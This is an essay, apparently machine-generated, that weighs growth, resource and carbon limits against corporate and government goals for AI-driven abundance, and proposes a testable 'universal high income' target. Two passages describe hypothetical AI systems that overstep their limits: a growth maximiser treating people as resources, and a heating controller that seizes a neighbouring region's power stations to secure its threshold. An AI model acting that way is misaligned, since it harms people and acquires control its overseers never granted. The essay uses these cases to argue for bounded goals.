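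Materials are a tighter constraint than energy. Hickel and Sullivan put the material footprint of rich countries at 28 tonnes per person a year. At that rate, ten billion people would need about 280 billion tonnes a year, 2.6 times what the world extracts now. There is probably enough copper, though.

A rich life can take less energy than the average American uses, though. *Synthetic biology for sustainable abundance*, an article that favours abundance, notes that the average person uses half as much energy in Japan as in the United States, and 37% as much in Britain. In the main scenario of the Global Justice Project's *Prosperity Within Limits?* (2026), every country reaches 60,000 euros per person by 2100. Poor regions grow by 3% to 4% a year and rich ones by at most 0.5%, while people everywhere take much of the gain as free time, halving their working hours. The project's *Chapter 1.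 Defining the Target* adds that clean energy alone would not keep warming below 2°C, so the scenario also needs different diets and more spending on services such as education and health. The scenario supports the high-income claim, but over 75 years rather than the ten that Musk expects.

### Does more energy or income make life better?

If wellbeing stopped improving at some level of consumption, the world could aim for that level rather than the American one. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues review studies that compare countries' average energy use with outcomes such as life expectancy. These studies find that improvements become very small above 100 to 150 GJ of primary energy per person. Japan uses about 140 GJ per person and has one of the world's longest life expectancies, while the United States uses twice as much and has a shorter one.

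This levelling off comes partly from how the measures work. Human biology limits life expectancy, and the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, schooling and income, caps how much each can count. The comparisons also reflect how countries use energy today, so they can't show how little a well-organised country would need. They are good evidence that Americans could use half as much energy and stay just as healthy, but weak evidence that they would be equally satisfied with their lives.

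Studies of income and happiness address that second question more directly. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed about 450,000 survey answers from Americans. They found that daily mood stopped improving above an income of about $75,000 a year, but people's overall rating of their lives kept rising. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth then used a phone app to ask about 33,000 working Americans how they felt at random moments, and found that mood also kept improving as income rose. In 2023 Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data and found that happiness kept rising with income for most people, but levelled off at around $100,000 among the unhappiest 15% to 20%.

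Changes over time are a better test of whether raising everyone's income makes people happier. The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that Americans had become no happier as their country grew richer. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that satisfaction had risen with income in Japan and most of the European countries they examined, but not in the United States.

Post-growth authors also cite the Genuine Progress Indicator, which subtracts costs such as pollution from economic output. *Basic Income and Human Needs Satisfaction* reports that it levelled off in rich countries in the 1970s. But that result depends on which costs the indicator's designers chose to subtract, so it is weak evidence of how people feel. Overall, the evidence suggests that extra income still makes people in rich countries a little more satisfied.

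### What AI could add

The world already uses about two and a half times the energy needed to give everyone a decent standard of living. A shortage of energy therefore can't explain why billions of people lack one, and AI that only made energy more plentiful would not change that.

Hickel and Sullivan put more weight on what economies produce and what essentials cost. They report that the share of Indonesians who could not afford basic food, clothing, heating and shelter rose from 23% in 1985 to 71% in 1998, even though GDP per person grew by 66%. The comparison exaggerates the trend, because 1998 was the worst year of the Asian financial crisis and food prices had soared. It still shows that high prices for essentials can quickly cancel the benefits of growth.

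Investment is the other obstacle. Hickel and Sullivan cite an estimate that building the missing homes, clinics and infrastructure by 2040 would take about 19 EJ a year. Spencer and Singh estimate that AI-driven growth could add a similar amount, 6 to 19 EJ, to yearly energy demand by 2035. But investors build where customers can pay, and few people who lack a toilet can pay for a sewer. Governments would have to tax some of the gains from AI and spend the revenue on such projects at home and abroad.

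AI and robots could help most with labour. If everyone in the world lived as the British did in 2012, with the same technology, each worker would have to work 68 hours a week, and there would be no other countries to import labour from. Robots could remove that obstacle using little energy. A robot that drew 500 watts and worked as many hours as one person in the "good life" scenario would use about 4.4 GJ a year, plus the energy needed to make it.

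Skilled labour is especially scarce in poor countries, and software can already replace some of it. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. This helps clinics without a radiologist, though patients still need the X-ray machine and months of drugs.

In a 2024 trial in Nigeria, secondary-school pupils who used an AI tutor after school, with a teacher's guidance, learned considerably more than pupils who did not attend the sessions. Some or all of the gain may have come from the extra lessons rather than the AI, but a cheap tutor could be very valuable where one teacher has 60 pupils.

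Farming may offer the largest gains. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa harvest about 2 tonnes of maize per hectare, compared with about 11 in the United States. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, which can help them decide when to sow. AI could also speed up breeding drought-tolerant crops. But much of the gap in yields exists because farmers cannot afford fertiliser, good seed and irrigation, which they already know how to use.

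## What the limits mean for long-term goals

The goals of companies and governments partly determine whether AI helps farmers who cannot afford fertiliser. As written, these goals rarely state how much people should have, by when, or how much harm to the climate is acceptable. Physical limits make some of them impossible to achieve, and many of the others are so vague that no outcome could count as failure.

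### The goals as written

Tesla's annual report gives its mission as "building a world of amazing abundance" (Tesla, 2025). Its earlier mission was to speed up the world's transition to sustainable energy, which anyone could measure by the clean share of energy use. The 2025 master plan changed the goal to "sustainable abundance". On Christmas Eve 2025, Musk replaced "sustainable" with "amazing", which he called "more joyful", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Says He's Removing 'Sustainable' From Tesla's Mission*. Tesla made the change official in January 2026 (Gasgoo, *Tesla Officially Announces New Mission*, 2026).

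Tesla's replacement of "sustainable" with "amazing" in its mission may not change what it builds. Its web page, *Building a World of Amazing Abundance*, still has a section headed "The Future is Sustainable". But "sustainable" was the only word in the mission that implied a physical limit, and "amazing" doesn't set a standard that anyone can test.

*Tesla promet toujours l'« abondance » sans dire à quoi elle ressemble* (24matins, 2026) points out that Tesla has not explained concretely what its abundance would look like. If abundance means the "elimination of scarcity" in Tesla's master plan, the mission relies on the claim that prices will fall to near zero, and it is unreachable because no factory can make more of the best locations. If it means only many more cars and robots, Tesla could succeed while billions of people still could not afford either.

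OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI therefore has a test for whether AGI has arrived, but none for whether it has benefited everyone. The mission can be read so strictly that it fails if a single translator loses her job to AI and gets nothing in return, or so loosely that a free chatbot for everyone would fulfil it. The mission relies at least on the needs claim, and also on the high-income claim if "benefits" means the excellent life that Altman wants for everyone.

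In its tax filing for 2022, OpenAI said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to The Fletcher School. The version it filed in late 2025 omits both "safely" and the clause about financial return, and Gioino (2026) reports concerns that profit will now come before safety. The charter still commits OpenAI to safety research, so the shorter mission is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, but it leaves outsiders with one fewer promise to hold the company to.

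Governments set more precise goals, at least for growth. Vietnam's National Assembly has set a target of at least 10% GDP growth in 2027, which would bring GDP per person to about $6,100 (VnExpress, *Quốc hội giao mục tiêu GDP 2027 tăng từ 10%*, 2026). The target looks reachable, since the economy grew by 9.01% in the first nine months of 2026 (Xinhua, *Vietnam gov't proposes double-digit GDP growth target for 2027*, 2026). If GDP per person kept growing by 10% a year, it would reach $60,000 in about 24 years.

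In a country with Vietnam's income, a growth target serves the needs claim and the high-income claim, and post-growth authors mostly object to growth targets in rich countries. The target serves no purpose if the growth comes from building things nobody uses, such as flats that stay vacant, which also adds to GDP. One year's target does not depend on endless growth, but a government that renews it every year with no end point is acting as if growth could be endless.

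China's government wants GDP to grow by 4.5% to 5% in 2026 and carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP to fall by about 3.8%, according to gov.cn. Together, these targets allow total emissions to rise by 0.5% to 1%. From 2026 to 2030, the government aims to cut emissions per unit of GDP by a total of 17% (Xinhua's *China to accelerate green transition, cut carbon emissions* (2026)). At 5% annual growth, that allows total emissions to rise by 6% over the five years. If AI raised annual growth to 10%, it would allow a rise of 34%.

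These are targets for relative decoupling, so they allow more emissions when the economy grows faster. China has also pledged to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035. An AI boom would make that target harder to meet because it limits total emissions.

The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which its members adopted in 2015, have a similar gap. Under target 8.4, countries should improve resource efficiency and "endeavour to decouple economic growth from environmental degradation" (UN). A country can endeavour without succeeding, and the target doesn't specify whether decoupling should be relative, absolute or sufficient. The UN set no number for decoupling, although target 8.1 sets a growth rate of at least 7% a year for the least developed countries. Target 8.4 assumes that the high-income claim is compatible with a healthy environment, and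 it requires very little because even a tiny improvement counts as progress.

Sustainable Development Goal target 12.2 is "By 2030, achieve the sustainable management and efficient use of natural resources" (Agenda 2030 LAC). Its indicators include the material footprint in total, per person and per unit of GDP, which can move in opposite directions. If a country's footprint grows by 10%, its population by 15% and its GDP by 30%, the footprint rises in total but falls by 4% per person and 15% per unit of GDP, so its government can choose to report a rise or a fall. UNEP's *SDG Indicator 12.2.1* also breaks the footprint down by type of material, which helps to show whether a country is using less coal or only less gravel. The target supports the needs claim by protecting resources that people will need later, but it sets no limit in tonnes, so nobody can tell when a country has met it.

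The European Union's AI Act has the broadest aim. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the "ultimate aim" of AI is to make people's lives better. This aim depends on none of the four claims, except perhaps the needs claim, because wellbeing can rise without any growth in output. No physical limit makes it unreachable. However, the phrase is in a recital, an introductory passage that explains the law without imposing duties. A company can obey every binding article while its product makes users lonelier, so the aim has little practical effect unless someone measures wellbeing and acts on the result.

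### Growth first

One way to choose better goals is to maximise growth and let the resulting wealth pay for everything else. The economist Tyler Cowen makes the best case for this in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). Small differences in growth compound over generations. Cowen calculates that if the United States had grown by one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were. A government that gives up a little growth for some other benefit may therefore leave future generations much poorer than they would have been.

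According to O'Neill and colleagues, supporters of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement, want intelligence and energy use to increase each other until both approach infinity. Waste heat alone makes that impossible on Earth. AI companies often adopt a narrower version of this idea, treating more capable models as a success in themselves. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) objects that capability is only a means, and that the race to increase it leaves its effect on people's lives largely unmeasured.

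A more serious objection to growth targets is that they ignore sinks. Suppose a coal plant would earn $100 million and do $150 million of damage, mostly to people in other countries and later decades. A government that maximises its own GDP would build the plant. Cowen would instead aim for the highest lasting growth rate of "Wealth Plus", which counts leisure, unpaid work at home and the environment as well as GDP. Economists would add a tax equal to the damage, which would turn the plant's profit into a loss of $50 million.

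Charging for damage is a good answer where people can price the damage, but a government that charges for all such damage is no longer putting GDP first. Nor can wealth be counted on to take care of everything else, given its poor record on basic needs. The world already uses about two and a half times the energy needed to give everyone a decent life, yet many people still lack one.

### Enough for everyone, within limits

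The economist Kate Raworth proposed a different kind of goal in 2012 and developed it in *Doughnut Economics* (2017). Her diagram has two rings. The inner ring is a social foundation of twelve needs, such as food, housing and a political voice, and the outer ring is an ecological ceiling of nine planetary boundaries. The goal is for a society to be between the rings, where everyone has enough and nature can withstand the pressure, whether GDP rises or falls on the way there.

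The world is far from this space. Fanning and Raworth (2025) found that world GDP more than doubled between 2000 and 2022 while pressure on the planet kept growing, and that progress on social needs would have to be five times faster to meet everyone's by 2030. O'Neill et al. (2018) studied about 150 countries and found none that met its people's basic needs at a sustainable level of resource use. These findings show how badly countries have done with the technology and institutions they have had, but they don't prove the goal is impossible. Estimates of the energy needed for decent living suggest that clean power could allow everyone's needs to be met within the planet's limits, at least for the climate.

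The Doughnut's decision rule is satisficing, a term the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough. O'Neill and colleagues use it to mean meeting several thresholds at once, where exceeding one can't make up for missing another. Suppose a government scores two plans out of 100 for health, housing and climate. The first gets 95, 95 and 20, and the second gets 65 for each. The first has the higher average, 70 against 65, but if every score must be at least 50, only the second passes.

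O'Neill and colleagues also apply the Doughnut to an imagined future with widespread AI. In their scenario, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It reduces land clearing and fertiliser pollution but adds to climate change and water use. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how strong GDP growth could hide these social and environmental harms.

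They argue that an AI system told to work on "getting us into the Doughnut" would be much less dangerous than one told to maximise GDP. They compare the GDP maximiser to the AI in philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, which has to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. An AI that pursued endless growth might likewise treat people as resources for its own expansion. This is sensible advice about what to ask of powerful AI systems. Companies already give AI agents tasks such as increasing sales, and a goal without an upper limit always gives the system a reason to acquire more.

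Thresholds alone do not make an AI safe. Suppose a system has to keep every home in a city above 18°C. Ordinary heating would succeed in 99% of winters, and taking over a neighbouring region's power stations would succeed in 99.9%. A system that maximises its chance of meeting the threshold would take over the power stations. Adding a threshold for the neighbours' homes would prevent this, which is a point in favour of the Doughnut's long list, but anything missing from the list would still be unprotected. Developers would also have to make the system accept a good enough chance of success and restrict the methods it can use.

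The main objection to thresholds as a goal for society is that society can forgo large gains by adopting them. If everyone has already passed the threshold for health, a cure for dementia adds nothing to the score. O'Neill and colleagues answer that satisficing still allows people to develop cures, art or faster computers once everyone has the minimum, as long as nobody falls below the floor and the economy stays under the ceiling.

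That answer works, but it turns the Doughnut into a set of conditions that many futures satisfy, so a society still needs a way to choose among them. Ruan and colleagues propose a measure called "Return on Flourishing", which compares how much an AI system or policy improves people's lives with the resources it uses, the risks it adds and the alternatives it displaces. They include safeguards so that a large gain in income, for example, cannot hide a serious loss in health or relationships. Nobody has yet tested the measure in a field trial or worked out how much weight each part should get. Ruan and colleagues don't think it is ready to serve as an AI system's reward, the score that training teaches the system to increase.

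### Cap the damage and ignore GDP

The environmental economist Jeroen van den Bergh thinks that supporters and opponents of growth both pay too much attention to GDP. In *Environment versus growth* (2011) he argues for what he calls "a-growth", which means being indifferent to whether GDP rises. Since GDP is a poor measure of welfare, he says, governments should pass good environmental and social policies and accept whatever growth results. King, Savin and Drews (2023) surveyed 789 climate policy researchers and found that 73% favoured either a-growth or degrowth, with a-growth the more popular of the two.

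A resource cap puts the idea into practice. Emissions equal GDP times emissions intensity, so the largest GDP a cap allows is the cap divided by that intensity. The table shows how fast an economy could grow under an emissions cap that falls by 5% a year.

| Yearly fall in emissions per unit of GDP | GDP growth the cap allows |
|---|---|
| 3% | −2.1% |
| 5% | 0% |
| 8% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 11.8% |

Supporters of green growth expect the outcomes in the lower rows and supporters of post-growth expect those in the upper rows, but both can vote for the same cap. If AI makes clean technology improve as fast as its developers hope, the cap would hardly slow the economy. If it doesn't, output would fall instead of the climate getting worse.

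Caps also prevent rebound from raising resource use. Suppose a country caps emissions at 100 units and its factories emit 2 units per product, so they can make 50 products. If engineers halve the emissions per product, the factories can make 100 products while emissions stay at 100. The whole efficiency gain goes to extra goods. A tax gives a weaker guarantee because it fixes the price of pollution but leaves the amount uncertain.

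The best evidence that caps work on a large scale comes from the European Union, which has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005 and lets companies trade permits under the cap. By 2024 these emissions had fallen by about half, while the EU's economy had grown. The 2008 financial crisis and subsidies for renewable energy also contributed to the fall.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest limits on data centres' energy use, or "compute budgets" that restrict how much computing they do. A cap on emissions would be a better way to protect the climate. It would stop a data centre from burning gas but allow one that ran on new solar panels and batteries, which could offer cheap medical advice or tutoring without much harm. There may be good safety reasons to limit computing, but those would apply even if all electricity were clean.

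Poor countries have the strongest reason to object to caps, since a limit on energy or emissions could slow poverty reduction. If the world capped final energy use at today's 450 EJ, ten billion people could use an average of 45 GJ each. That is barely more than the 43 GJ average needed to give everyone a decent life if inequality within countries stays at today's level. If permits under the cap were sold, rich buyers could also outbid poor ones.

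Defenders of caps reply that everyone could receive an equal share of the permits. A person who used 20 GJ of a 45 GJ share could sell the other 25 GJ for $250 a year, at a hypothetical price of $10 per GJ. The cap would then help the poor, provided that the money reached them and not people with ties to their government. Even so, a cap on energy would rule out the high-income claim, because people in rich countries now use an average of 154 GJ. A cap on carbon dioxide would not, so the objection is a good reason to cap carbon dioxide instead of energy.

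Any cap has to cover enough countries, because if only some limit emissions, factories can move to the rest. Since January 2026 the EU has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, which removes much of the reason to move. The charge doesn't stop a country that wants an industrial boom for its own purposes, and the military advantage Binder expects from such a boom would tempt many governments to leave a global agreement.

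### Protect the long-run potential

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has roughly 10¹³ stars, so if each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at the same time. He calculates that every second of delay in settling these stars loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives. The supercluster could run 10³⁸ digital minds at once if, as he assumes, a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and a human mind needs 10¹⁷.

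Bostrom argues that people should accept long delays in technology if these make extinction or permanent collapse less likely, even though these numbers seem to call for the fastest possible growth. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can speed up or slow down technology only by years or decades. If the future lasts at least a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth at least as much as ten million years of it. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. At that rate, a century of delay would put about one part in 50 million out of reach.

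The limits on growth don't rule out this goal, because a finite supply of energy can still support an immense number of lives. The goal doesn't depend on space travel either. If ten billion people lived on Earth at any time, each for 100 years, then 10¹⁷ people would live over a billion years, about 12 million times as many as are alive now. That would require a stable climate and an economy that holds steady without growing.

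Some of OpenAI's promises follow the same reasoning. In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This commitment gives up speed for safety. It is far easier to check than the mission, but still hard to enforce, because OpenAI would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough.

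Critics object that such large numbers can justify neglecting everyone alive today. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, a project that cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 100 million lives on average. A donor who accepted this reasoning would fund the project instead of saving a million children from malaria, even though nobody can measure a probability that small. The best reply is to concentrate on risks large enough to matter to people now. One percentage point of extinction risk equals about 80 million deaths among the living, on average. In a survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, 38% of computer scientists put the chance of outcomes from AI as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Those are opinions, not measurements, but even a risk a tenth as high would deserve a lot of attention without counting any future people.

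A deeper disagreement is about whether failing to create people harms anyone. Bostrom accepts that speed matters more if only people who already exist count, since about 60 million of them die every year and better medicine might save some. Someone with this view would accept a delay of a few years to avoid a serious risk, but not a delay of ten million years.

### Rewriting "universal high income"

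Musk's phrase could become a real goal if someone stated a level, a date, a resource budget, a rule for sharing what stays scarce, and a test of failure. One version would be:

> By 2060, everyone can consume goods and public services worth at least $20,000 a year, at 2025 prices and adjusted for local costs. The world emits no more than 525 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in total from 2026 onwards. Governments tax the rent of land and share the revenue equally.

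This level would give a family of four $80,000 a year. The American poverty line for such a family was $32,150 in 2025, though that counts only cash income and the $80,000 includes services such as schooling. Roughly 800 million people now live on $3 a day or close to it, and their consumption would have to rise about 18-fold to reach this level. That would take 34 years of growth at 8.9% a year, close to what China's economy achieved after 1978.

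How much the whole economy has to grow depends mostly on inequality. The formula that links minimum and average energy also gives a rough guide to income. The global Gini coefficient for income is about 0.6, compared with about 0.3 in the more equal rich countries. The table assumes that world GDP is now $210 trillion, that people and governments consume three-quarters of it, and that the population will be nine billion in 2036 and ten billion in 2060.

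| Deadline | GDP growth needed if the worldwide Gini falls to 0.3 | GDP growth needed if it stays at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 2.6% a year | 4.9% a year |
| 2036, Musk's date | 7.8% a year | 16.4% a year |

If global inequality fell to a Gini of 0.3, ordinary growth would be enough to reach the goal by 2060, and AI would only have to prevent a slowdown. Reaching it by 2036 would take more than twice the world economy's recent growth rate, even with that lower inequality. Reducing inequality that far would be an enormous political change, because most global inequality is between countries.

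The carbon budget gives an even chance of keeping warming to 1.7°C. Staying within it requires cutting emissions by about 7.5% a year, so if GDP grows 2.6% a year, emissions per unit of GDP have to fall by 9.8% a year. Britain managed 5.3% a year in its best recent period, and China's five-year goal works out to 3.7% a year. A budget for 2°C would lower the requirement to 6.3%. Anyone who adopts this goal therefore has to decide how much warming to accept, which Musk's phrase doesn't specify.

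Energy is the hardest part to build. At 85 GJ per person a year, the figure in Switzerland's net-zero plan, ten billion people would use 850 EJ a year. Supplying all of it with solar power would take about 80 times as many panels as the world had in 2025. Growth of 27% a year would reach that number by the mid-2040s. But if the world added only the 600 gigawatts a year that the IEA forecasts, solar would never supply more than about 6% of the total, because old panels wear out. Wind and nuclear power would also have to grow much faster to supply the rest.

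A cap on total raw materials is harder to justify, because weight is a poor guide to harm. If the material footprint per person kept rising half as fast as income, world extraction would reach about 180 billion tonnes a year by 2060, up from 107 billion. Even so, separate limits on cleared land, mine waste and water use would protect people and nature better than one limit on tonnes.

The tax on land addresses the scarcity that robots cannot remove. Suppose ten households live on sites that would rent for a total of $100,000 a year, and the government takes 80% of that rent and divides it equally, giving each household $8,000. A household on a $5,000 site pays $4,000 in tax, for a net gain of $4,000. One on a $30,000 site pays $24,000, for a net loss of $16,000. People who want the best locations can still have them, but they pay everyone else for them. The goal is to guarantee everyone a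 level of consumption rather than a rank, since no rule can give everyone the largest house in town.

The rewritten goal is compatible with giving people the money either as a basic income or as wages. O'Neill and colleagues worry that a basic income could leave a "meaning vacuum", and would rather use the gains from AI to guarantee jobs in areas such as teaching, mental health and restoring nature. In their analysis of 417 occupations, the newest AI threatens many jobs that people find satisfying, whereas older automation mostly threatened dull ones.

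The goal fails if surveys in 2060 find more than 1% of people below $20,000, or if total emissions pass 525 billion tonnes before then. It also needs earlier tests, while governments can still act on the results. If annual carbon dioxide emissions fell by 7.5% every year, they would go from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to about 18 billion in 2036. If they are still near 40 billion by then, governments will have to choose between a hotter planet, slower growth and a large effort to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

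### Which goals would survive new evidence

People who disagree about growth can still share a goal. Those who want to maximise long-term growth, those who want everyone inside the Doughnut and those who worry about the next billion years all have reason to prevent extinction. The table lists what would overturn each goal and marks the goals that make sense under at least three of the four approaches: growth, thresholds, caps and long-run potential.

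| Goal | Finding that would overturn it | Holds under several views? |
|---|---|---|
| Make energy use grow forever | Waste heat and the speed of light already rule it out | No |
| Eliminate all scarcity | Positional goods already rule it out | No |
| Maximise GDP | Growth that does more damage than the extra output is worth | No, and Cowen himself prefers a broader measure |
| Cap total energy use | Clean energy that does little harm, which solar power already comes close to | No |
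| Meet everyone's basic needs | Decent living turns out to take several times as much energy and material as researchers estimate | Yes: growth, thresholds, and caps with fair shares |
| Keep carbon dioxide within a budget | Cheap, large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air, which would make a strict budget unnecessary | Yes: thresholds, caps, long-run potential, and growth once prices include the damage |
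| Give everyone $20,000 a year by 2060 within the carbon budget | Clean energy construction stays near the IEA's forecast, or worldwide inequality hardly falls and growth stays below 4.9% | Yes: growth, thresholds and caps |
| Reduce the risk of human extinction | The risk turns out to be negligible, or nothing people do can change it | Yes: all four |
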